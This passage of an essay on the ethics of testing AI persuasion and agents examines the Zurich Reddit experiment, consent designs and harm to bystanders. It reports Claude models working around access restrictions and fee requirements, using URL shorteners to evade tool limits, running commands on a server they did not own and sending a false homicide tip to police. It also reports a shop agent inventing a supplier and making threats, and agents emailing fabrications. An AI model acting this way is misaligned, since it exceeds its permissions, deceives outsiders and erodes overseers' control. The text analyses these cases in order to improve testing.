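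The university's ethics commission told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the project yielded important insights and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. No evidence has emerged that any particular member was seriously harmed, but the researchers had not set out to measure distress, and a rape survivor who had confided in a fictitious one might not want to say so publicly. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, objected on scientific as well as ethical grounds. "Bad science is bad ethics," he said in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Exposing people to risk is easier to justify if the study can answer its question, and the Zurich team's comparison with humans could give only a rough answer.

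In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research worried about the experiment's consequences for other scientists. It pointed out that companies have cited earlier scandals as a reason to restrict outside researchers while continuing to experiment on their own users.

### What happened afterwards

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to discourage publication and waited for its answer before telling the members on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. By the end of the month the researchers had decided not to publish, and they later apologized in full. One of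 them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It also said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. But the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that none of its staff or students were involved while it ran. If so, the people responsible for the experiment had no institution supervising them and were relying on a review by one they had left.

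Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she first had to work out whether the university or the individuals were responsible. Reddit improved its automated detection of such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. By late 2026, no outcome of the legal demands or the university's internal inquiry appears to have been made public.

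Withholding the paper denied the researchers a publication, as the moderators wanted. But the abstract had already spread, people still quote its 18% figure, and nobody outside the team can check that figure against the full data.

The case has not ended research on Reddit users without their consent. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes accounts that gave awards to Reddit users without asking for their consent. One account's profile said it was a bot. The researchers judged it pointless to debrief people by private message, since few would remember the award, and planned a public post instead. That may be reasonable for an award from a self-declared bot, but it would be a poor way to reach someone who changed her mind because of an invented story about rape.

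### OpenAI's offline test

The moderators called the experiment unnecessary, noting that OpenAI had tested its models on material from the same forum without posting anything there. OpenAI (2024) describes this test in the document released with its o1 model. The models wrote replies to existing posts, and recruited raters scored the persuasiveness of AI and human replies from 1 to 5. The raters did not know the people who had posted and had no contact with them.

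OpenAI reported that GPT-4o and the o1 models were in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, below the 95th percentile, its threshold for clearly superhuman performance. Percentile here means the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. A model at the 85th percentile is therefore not necessarily more persuasive than 85% of people, and a reply rated 2 counts as a win over one rated 1 even if neither would change anyone's mind. The Zurich team's 99th percentile ranks success rates among active members, so the two figures can't be compared, even though both tests included GPT-4o.

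Testing offline leaves the forum undisturbed and has practical advantages too. Every rater can see replies to the same posts, no post disappears halfway through, and a developer can repeat the test for each new model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company repeated the test a few weeks later and used the ratings in assessing the model's risks. Nobody tried to change the minds of the forum's members, though they hadn't agreed to this use of their posts either.

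The test's weakness is that raters judged arguments about somebody else's opinion. A rater who thinks a reply ought to persuade the poster may just like how it reads. Dönmez and Falenska ran a similar comparison with posts and comments written before 2016, which guarantees that no chatbot wrote the human ones. They chose human comments that had won deltas, but crowdworkers still thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. One of the three models was a version of GPT-3.5, which had reached only the 38th percentile in OpenAI's test. The studies used different raters, questions and instructions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But an offline score evidently depends a great deal on how researchers obtain it.

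Offline ratings also miss much of what the Zurich team wanted to know, including whether a poster would notice the reply among dozens of others, answer it and concede the point, and whether Reddit would catch the account first. So the moderators were wrong to treat OpenAI's test as a full substitute. But they had a better case than the researchers on whether the added realism was justified, because the Zurich experiment could not even establish whether profiling the posters had helped persuade them.

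## Choosing a setting and a form of consent

There are several forms of consent between secrecy and warning everyone that an AI is about to try to change their mind, and some of them hardly seem to affect how people behave. The Zurich researchers defended secrecy as though such a warning were the only alternative. The choice of consent depends partly on where the test takes place. People can read a consent form before installing a browser extension, but not before scrolling past a stranger's comment.

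### Asking participants first

Full disclosure means telling people the purpose of the test, what will happen to them and what the risks are. It gives them the most choice and the most opportunity to adjust their behaviour. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, came close to full disclosure. They invited Reddit users to join four weeks of political discussion, explained the procedure in words and pictures, and checked that people had understood before asking for consent. With the participants' permission, they also collected what the same people wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

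Participants' comments in the study were longer than their other Reddit comments and slightly less toxic, averaging 0.11 against 0.14 on an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Knowing that researchers were reading may have made people more careful. But they were also answering set political questions in a new group, while their other comments could be about anything, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The participants were mostly liberal, well educated and interested in politics. There is no way to tell how much of that came from the consent form and how much from the kind of person who clicks on an advertisement for a study.

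A researcher can also get consent to a study without revealing its exact topic, as Velez and colleagues did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered posts in volunteers' X feeds and gave them only "essential information about the study's purpose". Afterwards 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that a participant "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". This form of consent seems to have little effect on behaviour when the treatment is subtle.

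It still affects who takes part. Across two survey companies, 5,626 people began the screening task and 1,256 finished the study. Few of the others can be counted as refusals, because many had a phone or browser that couldn't run the software, and the researchers turned away people whose feeds contained little politics. One company approached only desktop users and told them they would have to install something. There, 78% of those who started the screening installed the software, compared with 41% at the other company.

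Researchers who don't tell participants the topic of a study should still tell them the risks. Some of the volunteers on X saw additional hostile political posts, which made them angrier while reading. A consent form can mention that possibility without revealing what the researchers expect to find.

The next step down is consent to possible deception. People agree that the researchers may mislead them about something, and learn the truth in a debriefing. They might then spend the whole study looking for the trick. In a 2010 pain experiment, Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found that such a warning did not weaken the placebo effect, which is encouraging because that effect depends partly on belief. But the result may not apply to political persuasion, and there is little evidence on how people treat a chatbot once they have agreed that it may deceive them.

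Debriefing also requires a way to reach people. Gaysynsky and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to test deceptive or manipulative strategies use a website they control, so they can explain everything at the end if they could not do so at the start.

### Permission from a community, opting out, or no consent

Sometimes a researcher seeks consent from a forum's moderators instead of its members. J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of Reddit's r/science forum on an experiment covering 2,190 discussions, some of which displayed the forum's rules at the top. As Oswald and colleagues note, emphasising the rules brought in more comments from newcomers. Nobody told members individually about the test, so they went on behaving normally, and there was no self-selection within the forum. There is still selection between forums, since only those with willing moderators take part.

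Moderators' permission is valuable because they know their members and can spot a bad idea early. But it isn't consent, because the members did not appoint them to give it. Relying on their permission is easiest to defend when a study tests something moderators could do anyway, such as posting the rules, and much harder when it profiles individual members.

With an opt-out, everyone is in the test unless they decline. The best evidence on who this recruits comes from medicine. In 2005, Cornelia Junghans and colleagues described a trial with 510 angina patients. Some patients had to reply before the researchers would contact them, and the researchers contacted the rest unless they declined. In the first group 38% eventually came to the clinic, compared with 50% in the second, and those who came from the first group were healthier. A chatbot test that relies on volunteers could miss the most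 isolated users in the same way. But an opt-out gives people a choice only if they see the notice, and those who see it may change how they behave.

Terms of service have no such effect, because hardly anyone reads them with a particular experiment in mind. *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (2017) reports a survey in which three in five respondents knew that the terms allowed platforms to share their data with third parties. Nearly two-thirds thought platforms should not share it for research, although they objected less if the research used only public posts or kept people anonymous. People can evidently know about a term without agreeing with it. The survey also asked about sharing data, which is milder than being experimented on. Straub and Burton (2025) say in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* that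 ethics boards are right not to accept terms of service as informed consent.

A test without consent or notice captures the most natural behaviour and loses nobody at sign-up, but its results can still be misread. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* gave awards to Reddit users who had just posted. People tend to post in bursts, so these users were likely to go quiet soon afterwards, and even the control group became less active. Without that group, the awards would have seemed to reduce activity.

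People who don't know about a test also can't leave it when it goes wrong. Straub and Burton describe a well-meant and seemingly harmless experiment in which researchers replied with corrections to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users then shared more partisan, toxic and low-quality material.

A researcher should start with full disclosure and tell participants less only when there is a specific reason to think full disclosure would distort the results. In that case, withholding the study's topic will often be enough.

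### What each setting offers

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare seven settings on nine properties. The four that matter most for choosing a form of consent are realism, control over what people see, independence from the platform, and compliance, which covers consent, data protection law and the platform's own rules. The table leaves out surveys and computer simulations and adds purpose-built services, which Condom-Tibau and colleagues did not rate. The ratings for those services are based on how the chatbot of Velez and colleagues and the forums of Oswald and colleagues worked.

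| Setting | Realism | Control | Independence from the platform | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated platform | Limited | High | High | High |
| Browser extension | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ordinary accounts on a closed platform | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Open platform | High | Medium | Medium | Fairly high |
| Partnership with a company | High | High | Low | Limited, since users are seldom told |
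| Purpose-built chatbot or forum | Fairly high | High | High for a chatbot, medium for a forum on Reddit | High |

The ratings describe types of experiment, and a particular study can do better than the rating for its type. Browser extensions get a low rating for control because they can't change how a platform produces or distributes posts, but Piccardi and colleagues used one to cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%. Partnerships get a low rating for compliance mainly because companies rarely ask users for consent, but the largest partnership so far did ask. The table is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

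### A simulated page

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what makes people trust an AI assistant that appears beside a social media post. They showed 270 American Reddit users a copy of a Reddit page, with the same post, comments and vote counts for everyone. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact check. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its answers.

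The assistant with three functions seemed more versatile, as intended. It did not reliably seem more intelligent or more trustworthy, and neither did the one that explained itself. Because nothing else on the page varied, Mao and colleagues can be fairly sure what caused the one difference they found. But participants visited only once and judged answers the researchers had prepared in advance, so the study can't show whether someone who reads the assistant's fact checks every day comes to rely on them. A developer could use a page like this to discard weak designs before testing the rest on real users.

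### Changing volunteers' feeds

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and Science published it in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted posts before they reached the screen and sent them to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight features, including support for partisan violence, dislike of the other party's supporters and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Any post with at least four counted as hostile.

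The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, they moved hostile posts further down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others'. The added posts were ones X had recommended to people with the same politics. The control groups' posts went through the same server, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds when opening the feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Anger and sadness, measured by questions placed inside the feed, also changed by four or five points out of 100, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

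The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of two degrees, but the intervals imply a standard error of about one degree, which lowers that chance to about 50%. Both estimates may therefore be too high, like the 2010 Facebook estimate. But two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and that would be unlikely to happen twice by chance.

A larger test suggests that the effect is small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five ways of promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. On average, the five changes reduced their index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. By the simple sample-size formula, a test would need about 21,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small. Stray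 and colleagues had 9,386 in total and surveyed them repeatedly to make up some of the difference.

The researchers also had trouble keeping participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, little more than half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed. The extension worked only on computers, so anyone who also used X on a phone saw the ordinary feed there, which probably diluted the effect.

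A researcher could use the same method to study a chatbot without the company's help, for example by removing flattery from its replies before volunteers read them. Volunteers would have to use the website instead of the phone app, and the researcher would have to check that the company's terms allow the study.

### A forum built for the study

Oswald and colleagues instead created six private forums on Reddit and randomly assigned 520 people to them, about 87 to each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, they posted 20 political questions in every forum. In two forums, they paid members $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. In another two, they reminded members to be civil and turned on Reddit's automatic filters. In the last two, they did none of these things.

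Payment spread the conversation more evenly among members, although many still wrote little or nothing. The civility reminders had no detectable effect, perhaps because the discussions were already polite.

In the surveys, people who never posted were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. Among people who did post, those who saw the discussions that way wrote more. A study of only the 5,819 comments would have missed the views of people who never posted.

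The main weakness is the small number of forums, because members of a forum influence each other. If the correlation between their outcomes is just 0.05, the formula for clusters divides the effective sample size by 1 + 86 × 0.05, or 5.3, so 520 participants provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. With only two forums for each treatment, one quarrelsome member could also make a treatment look bad. The researchers accepted this because they wanted groups large enough to feel like real ones.

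The Zurich team could have recruited paid volunteers to a debating forum and told them that some accounts might belong to AI systems, but not which ones. These volunteers would have known more than ordinary Reddit users do, and their forum would have had no history or friendships. But the team could have compared AI with human writers fairly and checked later whether any changes of opinion had lasted.

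### An open platform

Bluesky looks much like X, but outsiders can replace some of its parts. A user can choose an app, a feed or a labelling service that someone else has built and still see the same network. A few teams have already used this to test alternative feeds and apps. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose testing warning labels on false posts there. The researchers would write a service that labels the posts, then make their own version of Bluesky's app that shows the labels to only some participants. People would give consent when they installed the app, and the researchers would not need the company's cooperation.

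The app could record how long someone looked at a post, or whether she wrote a reply and then deleted it. Public data never includes this information, which would help in a study of persuasion because many people change their minds without saying so. Collecting it is also close surveillance, which participants should know about before they agree.

The plan gives up some realism to protect people outside the study. The app would only pretend to share false posts, and it would hide participants' new posts from other Bluesky users, so participants may well notice that their friends have suddenly stopped replying. The researchers would also recruit through advertisements or survey companies, so some participants would be new to Bluesky. Together, these choices make the test close to a simulated platform with real posts in it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge these compromises, but their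 high rating for realism better fits a test on people who already use Bluesky and whose posts still reach their friends.

It is also hard work, because the researchers would have to replace the app's branding, legal documents and error reporting, and keep their own servers running throughout. A small team without an engineer would probably do better with a private forum.

### The 2020 election partnership

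Only a company can change the feed on everyone's phone as well as their computer. Before the 2020 US election Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments designed jointly by its own researchers and outside academics. Unlike the people in Facebook's earlier experiments, these users had consented. Over about three months:

- 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users were in a test that replaced some people's usual feed with one showing the newest posts first. That feed contained more political and untrustworthy content, and people spent less time on it.
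- 23,377 Facebook users were in a test that cut the posts some people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.
- Another group of Facebook users stopped seeing posts that other people had reshared. They saw less political news and knew less about the news.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarization, and Stray and colleagues call the results "robust null effects". They are good evidence that altering one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if Meta changed everybody's feed for years, because the participants' friends and the news media would then react to the change too.

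Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think it should be a model for other partnerships. He described the academics as having "independence by permission". They had the final say over the content of their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data, and outsiders who don't know what a company can measure can't know what data to request. Meta could also decide whether there would be another such project.

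In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce harmful content. Straub and Burton count 63 of these changes and fault the paper on the newest-first feed for not declaring them. If the changes had made the usual feed less harmful, replacing it might have made less difference than in a normal year.

Andrew Guess and his co-authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm as it stood during the election, and had warned that the results might differ under other conditions. That is a good defence of the experiment, because both groups went through the same weeks and the comparison between them is sound. But the reply doesn't justify the broader claim many readers took from the study, that Facebook's algorithm has little to do with polarization.

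Chatbot researchers will face the same difficulty more often, because companies update their models and instructions all the time. Researchers who partner with a company should get a written commitment that it will either leave the control group's version alone or record and date every change. The paper should list those changes.

### Involving users in the rules

Participants in the 2020 experiments could agree or refuse, but they had no say in what the researchers would ask of them. Straub and Burton propose giving users a say. Users would help write consent notices and study plans in workshops. Paid juries of randomly chosen users, advised by experts, would review particular proposals. Advisory boards would represent groups with more at stake, so a study of mood might consult mental health advocates. Ethics committees would keep their legal powers and use this input as guidance.

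*Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* argues that researchers themselves benefit from knowing which practices are likely to upset people, and which people, because they can then reconsider the practice or prepare a public explanation. The Zurich team learned what the forum's members thought of invented stories of trauma only after the experiment ended.

Straub and Burton recognise that the process would take time and money, that some users would not want to take part, and that a platform might try to dominate the discussion. They answer that research on citizens' assemblies and similar bodies shows ordinary people can handle complicated decisions with good support. They also want independent facilitators, public records and rotating membership.

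Other difficulties are harder to fix. Straub and Burton describe the juries as "critical decision-making bodies" but would not require researchers to use one, so those with the most worrying plans could opt out. The proposal is also aimed at academics, although companies run far more experiments. Straub and Burton also recommend publishing summaries of research in progress, which could reveal the topic of a study that depends on keeping it secret. A jury could withhold its report until the test ends, but then the public could not object in time.

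A jury also cannot consent on behalf of other users, some of whom may object to arguing with a hidden AI even if no juror does. The research on attitudes to A/B tests suggests that the jurors' verdict will also depend on how the experiment is described to them. They might well approve of "AI accounts that offer counterarguments" but reject the same study after reading a comment in which one of those accounts claims to have survived a rape. The jurors should therefore read the messages that participants will receive, including the worst ones the system produces in trials.

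## Testing agents that deal with people outside the study

A platform can put its users on a jury because it knows who they are. But an AI agent, a system that acts by itself, such as by sending messages or filling in forms, also affects people who use neither the platform nor the agent. Suppose a developer recruits volunteers, who sign a consent form, and lets an agent haggle over second-hand furniture for them. A woman selling a sofa to one of them hasn't consented and may never learn about the test. She is a bystander, a person affected by a test who is neither a participant nor a user of the system.

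### Why bystanders are a different problem

Everyone directly affected by Facebook's experiments had an account, and so did the friends to whom researchers traced the voting message. Accepting the site's terms was poor consent, but Facebook could have used the accounts to exclude minors or notify everyone afterwards. The Zurich researchers knew less about the people they wrote to, though these people had at least joined a forum for arguments. Developers whose agent shops for sofas can't know in advance whom it will contact, so they can't screen out a seller who is sixteen, ill, or desperate for the money.

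The developer's measure of success can make this worse. If success means a lower price, the agent succeeds at the seller's expense. An agent that talks 100 sellers down by an extra $20 each has cost people outside the study $2,000, and the developer will record that as good performance.

Research rules may not protect the seller either. The Common Rule covers only people whom researchers study, so a team that analyses only how well its agent haggles can argue that it is studying the agent and that an ethics board has nothing to review. A similar case arose at Princeton University in 2021, in a study that used no AI. Researchers emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy law, and the university's board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. The emails cited a legal deadline for replying, and many operators took them as the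 first step towards a lawsuit. Some consulted lawyers. The researchers stopped the study and apologised. An agent could cause the same trouble for far more people at very little cost.

### What Claude did on real websites

The best-documented case of an AI system contacting bystanders during tests comes from a company's report on itself. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

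- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have done so;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using URL-shortening services to get around the limits of the tool that fetches web pages for the model.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, because they had asked it not to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

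Several cases began with ordinary tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that one model needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis, could not reach it, and ran commands on the university's server. Another was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

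Forms matter most when testing social capabilities, because a person may read what the agent writes. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was visiting randomly selected web pages as part of an automated task, making up example tasks for each page and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 pm.

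Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive but, as the company admits, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions leaves open anything its writer didn't foresee, and choosing pages at random made the model's possible actions harder to foresee. It would have been safer to let the model read any page but submit forms only on sites that Anthropic controlled.

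Better wording might not have been enough, though. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard from the company on 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the same date. Anthropic's report says it contacted them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police therefore heard from Anthropic about 81 days after the model sent the tip, and nine or ten days after the company discovered it.

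When the police checked the website's records, they found that the tip had been marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, and the police found no sign that their systems had been breached. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and told companies to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. They said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

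Both sides have a point. The impact was minimal, as Anthropic says, but only because the tip ended up in a spam folder, which was not part of Anthropic's test design. If a detective had read it, there would have been no witness to call back, and a resident of that street who fit a suspect's description might have come under suspicion. The agent would never have contacted that resident, and no debriefing could have reached them.

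Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. The distinction makes little difference to the police, but it matters more to someone planning a test, because it means an agent can deceive a stranger even when nobody is testing persuasion and the agent has nothing to gain.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also moved some evaluations offline or stopped running them, changed its training, and built software that blocked all the reported cases in its own test. This was a weak test, because the engineers already knew which cases the software had to catch. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but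 said it underlined the need for independent verification. The police found the tip in their own records, but for the rest the public must rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

In another incident that summer, a model in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to persuade a software maintainer who had no part in the test.

### Two deliberate trials

Anthropic's website cases were accidents, but other teams have put agents in contact with people on purpose. How much trouble the agents caused depended mostly on who those people were.

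In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them employees, over the office's chat system. The model also wrote to wholesalers, but its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

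Customers soon found that they could talk the shopkeeper into giving them discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. The model agreed and said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. A ten-minute survey experiment would have ended before the model repeated the mistake it had admitted.

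The model also invented a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee of the company pointed this out, it replied irritably and threatened to find another supplier. Later it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In a second phase of the project, it offered somebody a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. These incidents were funny to colleagues who knew they were dealing with an AI, but they would have caused real problems for a small wholesaler that received the threat or a stranger who took the job offer seriously.

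The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gave its agents more freedom. Each AI model has its own computer, internet access and email account, and the models work together on goals such as raising money for charity while the public watches online. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 post by the organisers, reported that the Claude agents had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails reached nobody.

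That Christmas, the organisers gave the agents the goal of performing random acts of kindness. One agent sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The message was polite and disclosed that it came from an AI, but Pike responded furiously in public. Simon Willison, who had also written about the Reddit experiment, didn't mind agents making mistakes in an experiment, but he objected to wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought a person should have reviewed the emails. The organisers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

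Pike lost only a minute or two, but that doesn't make the reaction excessive, because the burden on each recipient of a mass email always looks small to the sender. The AI Village learned something useful about how agents misreport their own achievements, but it could have learned nearly all of it from unsent drafts.

### Simulated people

The safest design involves no outsiders. A second AI model or a script plays the seller in a negotiation, and the agent's messages go to a mailbox on the tester's own computer. The tester can run the same negotiation a thousand times and try things that nobody should try on a real person. Anthropic has used invented companies and colleagues to study blackmail and corporate espionage by its models.

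Simulations lose much of the realism of dealing with actual people. A simulated seller answers at once, doesn't show the message to her brother, and can't feel cheated a week later. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the situation as a test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. The Bureau asked what such findings can prove, since researchers construct the scenarios deliberately. They can prove that a behaviour is possible, which is often enough reason to fix it, but not how often it would occur or how people would react to it.

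A simulation also protects outsiders only if the agent cannot reach anything outside it. In the security incidents that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026, models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they acted against real organisations. A tester cannot rely on a model to avoid harm once it suspects that the situation is real. Anthropic found that one model still took harmful actions after researchers had edited a transcript to make this clearer. The tester should therefore try to reach an outside address from the agent's computer before the test and confirm that the attempt fails.

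### Recruited people

Developers can test agents on real people who agree to it first. For example, a developer could pay 200 regular sellers of second-hand goods to agree that some of the buyers who message them over the next month will be AI agents. The sellers would sell their own goods and keep the money, and the developer would reimburse them for whatever they lost to the agent's haggling. Afterwards, the developer could ask the sellers whether they felt pressured or misled, which a simulation can't reveal.

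These sellers would be more suspicious than most, and some might try to trick any buyer who seemed artificial. This was a serious problem in the office shop, where the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed finding out how they could trick the shopkeeper. The trial was therefore a good test of how the model resists manipulation, but not of how it would serve the public. Mixing in human buyers would help, because if only one message in five comes from an agent, a seller has little reason to test each buyer.

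The agent must also contact only participants. The mail system can enforce this by blocking mail to any address not on the participant list. Instructing the agent to write only to participants is weaker protection. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, in its own tests, had found Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission.

### Real people, with approval before each message

In the next design, the agent works on the live internet and chooses whom to contact, but software holds each message until a person has read and approved it. This would have stopped both the note to Pike and the Philadelphia tip, provided that "message" included everything the agent sends that might reach somebody. Forms, such as the one on the police website, need approval just as email does, and so do comments, bookings and phone calls.

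Reviewing messages takes fairly little time. At two minutes each, the AI Village's 300 emails would have taken ten hours over two weeks, or about 45 minutes a day. Reviewing them well is harder. The Zurich researchers reviewed their AI-written comments and still let the invented trauma counsellor through. Reviewers need a short written list of reasons to refuse a message, such as a false statement, an offer that commits somebody to something, or content the recipient has no reason to want. They should also have no stake in how many messages go out.

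Requiring approval makes the test somewhat less realistic, because people outside the study are dealing with both the agent and its reviewer. A negotiation slows down if the reviewer is asleep, and nobody learns how a seller would have reacted to a message that the reviewer refused. But if the tester keeps every refused draft, they can still see what the agent would have sent, which is usually the greater concern.

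After a run of harmless drafts, testers are tempted to stop reviewing too early. If none of the first *n* drafts is harmful, the true rate of harmful drafts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 harmless drafts, that upper limit is 1 in 100, so an agent that then sent 10,000 unreviewed messages might send 100 harmful ones.

### Open access

With open access, the agent can contact anyone, and nobody checks first. This design loses no realism, but it does nothing to prevent harm before it occurs, so the tester depends on noticing trouble quickly and on stopping rules set in advance.

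Automatic checks can replace some of the reviewing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Catching a false statement in a polite message is a different task. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was meant to have web access and did not break out of a test environment.

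There is still a case for open access. Anthropic's suspension covers its internal evaluations, but its customers still use agents on the live web. If developers never test there, their customers will be the first to learn how a new agent treats strangers, and will probably keep worse records than developers would. The case is strongest for contacts the recipient invites, such as ordering from a shop at the listed price or asking a company's help desk about opening hours, and even then only after a period of approved messages has gone well. It is very weak for tip lines, emergency services, courts, or anyone the agent is trying to persuade.

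### What bystanders should be told

An agent's message should state near the top that an AI wrote it, who is running the test, and how to reach a person there. For an agent that only visits websites, the browser can send the same details with each request, as many search engines' crawlers already do. People probably will treat an AI differently once they know, which is the usual objection to telling them. But a product offered in the European Union will generally have to disclose the AI anyway under Article 50 of the AI Act, so a test without disclosure would measure a situation that the law is meant to prevent.

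The main practical use of disclosure is to let the recipient complain. It doesn't make a message welcome, as Pike's reaction shows. The Philadelphia form arrived with its contact fields empty, so anyone with doubts about it in July would have had nobody to ask. The contact address has to reach someone who reads the mail every day and can switch the agent off.

Logs serve a similar purpose inside the team. The tester should list every outgoing action with its time, recipient, exact text and approver, and keep this list separate from the agent's full transcripts. The transcripts are useful later, and Anthropic could search 481 million of them for further incidents only because it had kept them. But the false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks, and a daily list of the forms its agents had submitted might well have revealed it the next morning. The logs will also contain replies from bystanders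 who never agreed to any of this, so the tester should delete their names and replies once they are no longer needed for the analysis, and should not publish them.

Testers should afterwards notify anyone who received false information, lost time or money, or appears in data the testers intend to keep. They probably don't need to notify a help desk that answered one question about opening hours. The notice should explain what the agent did and which statements were untrue, and offer to delete the person's data and repay any loss. If false information has gone to the police, a hospital or an employer, the notice should go out the same day, before the technical review, because the recipient may be about to act on that information.

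The law may not require any of this. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported in October that the White House was making AI companies report security incidents. The police found no breach in Philadelphia, so a rule limited to security might not cover a false tip. A company could also report an incident to the White House without telling the person who received the message.

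## Setting limits on harm before the test starts

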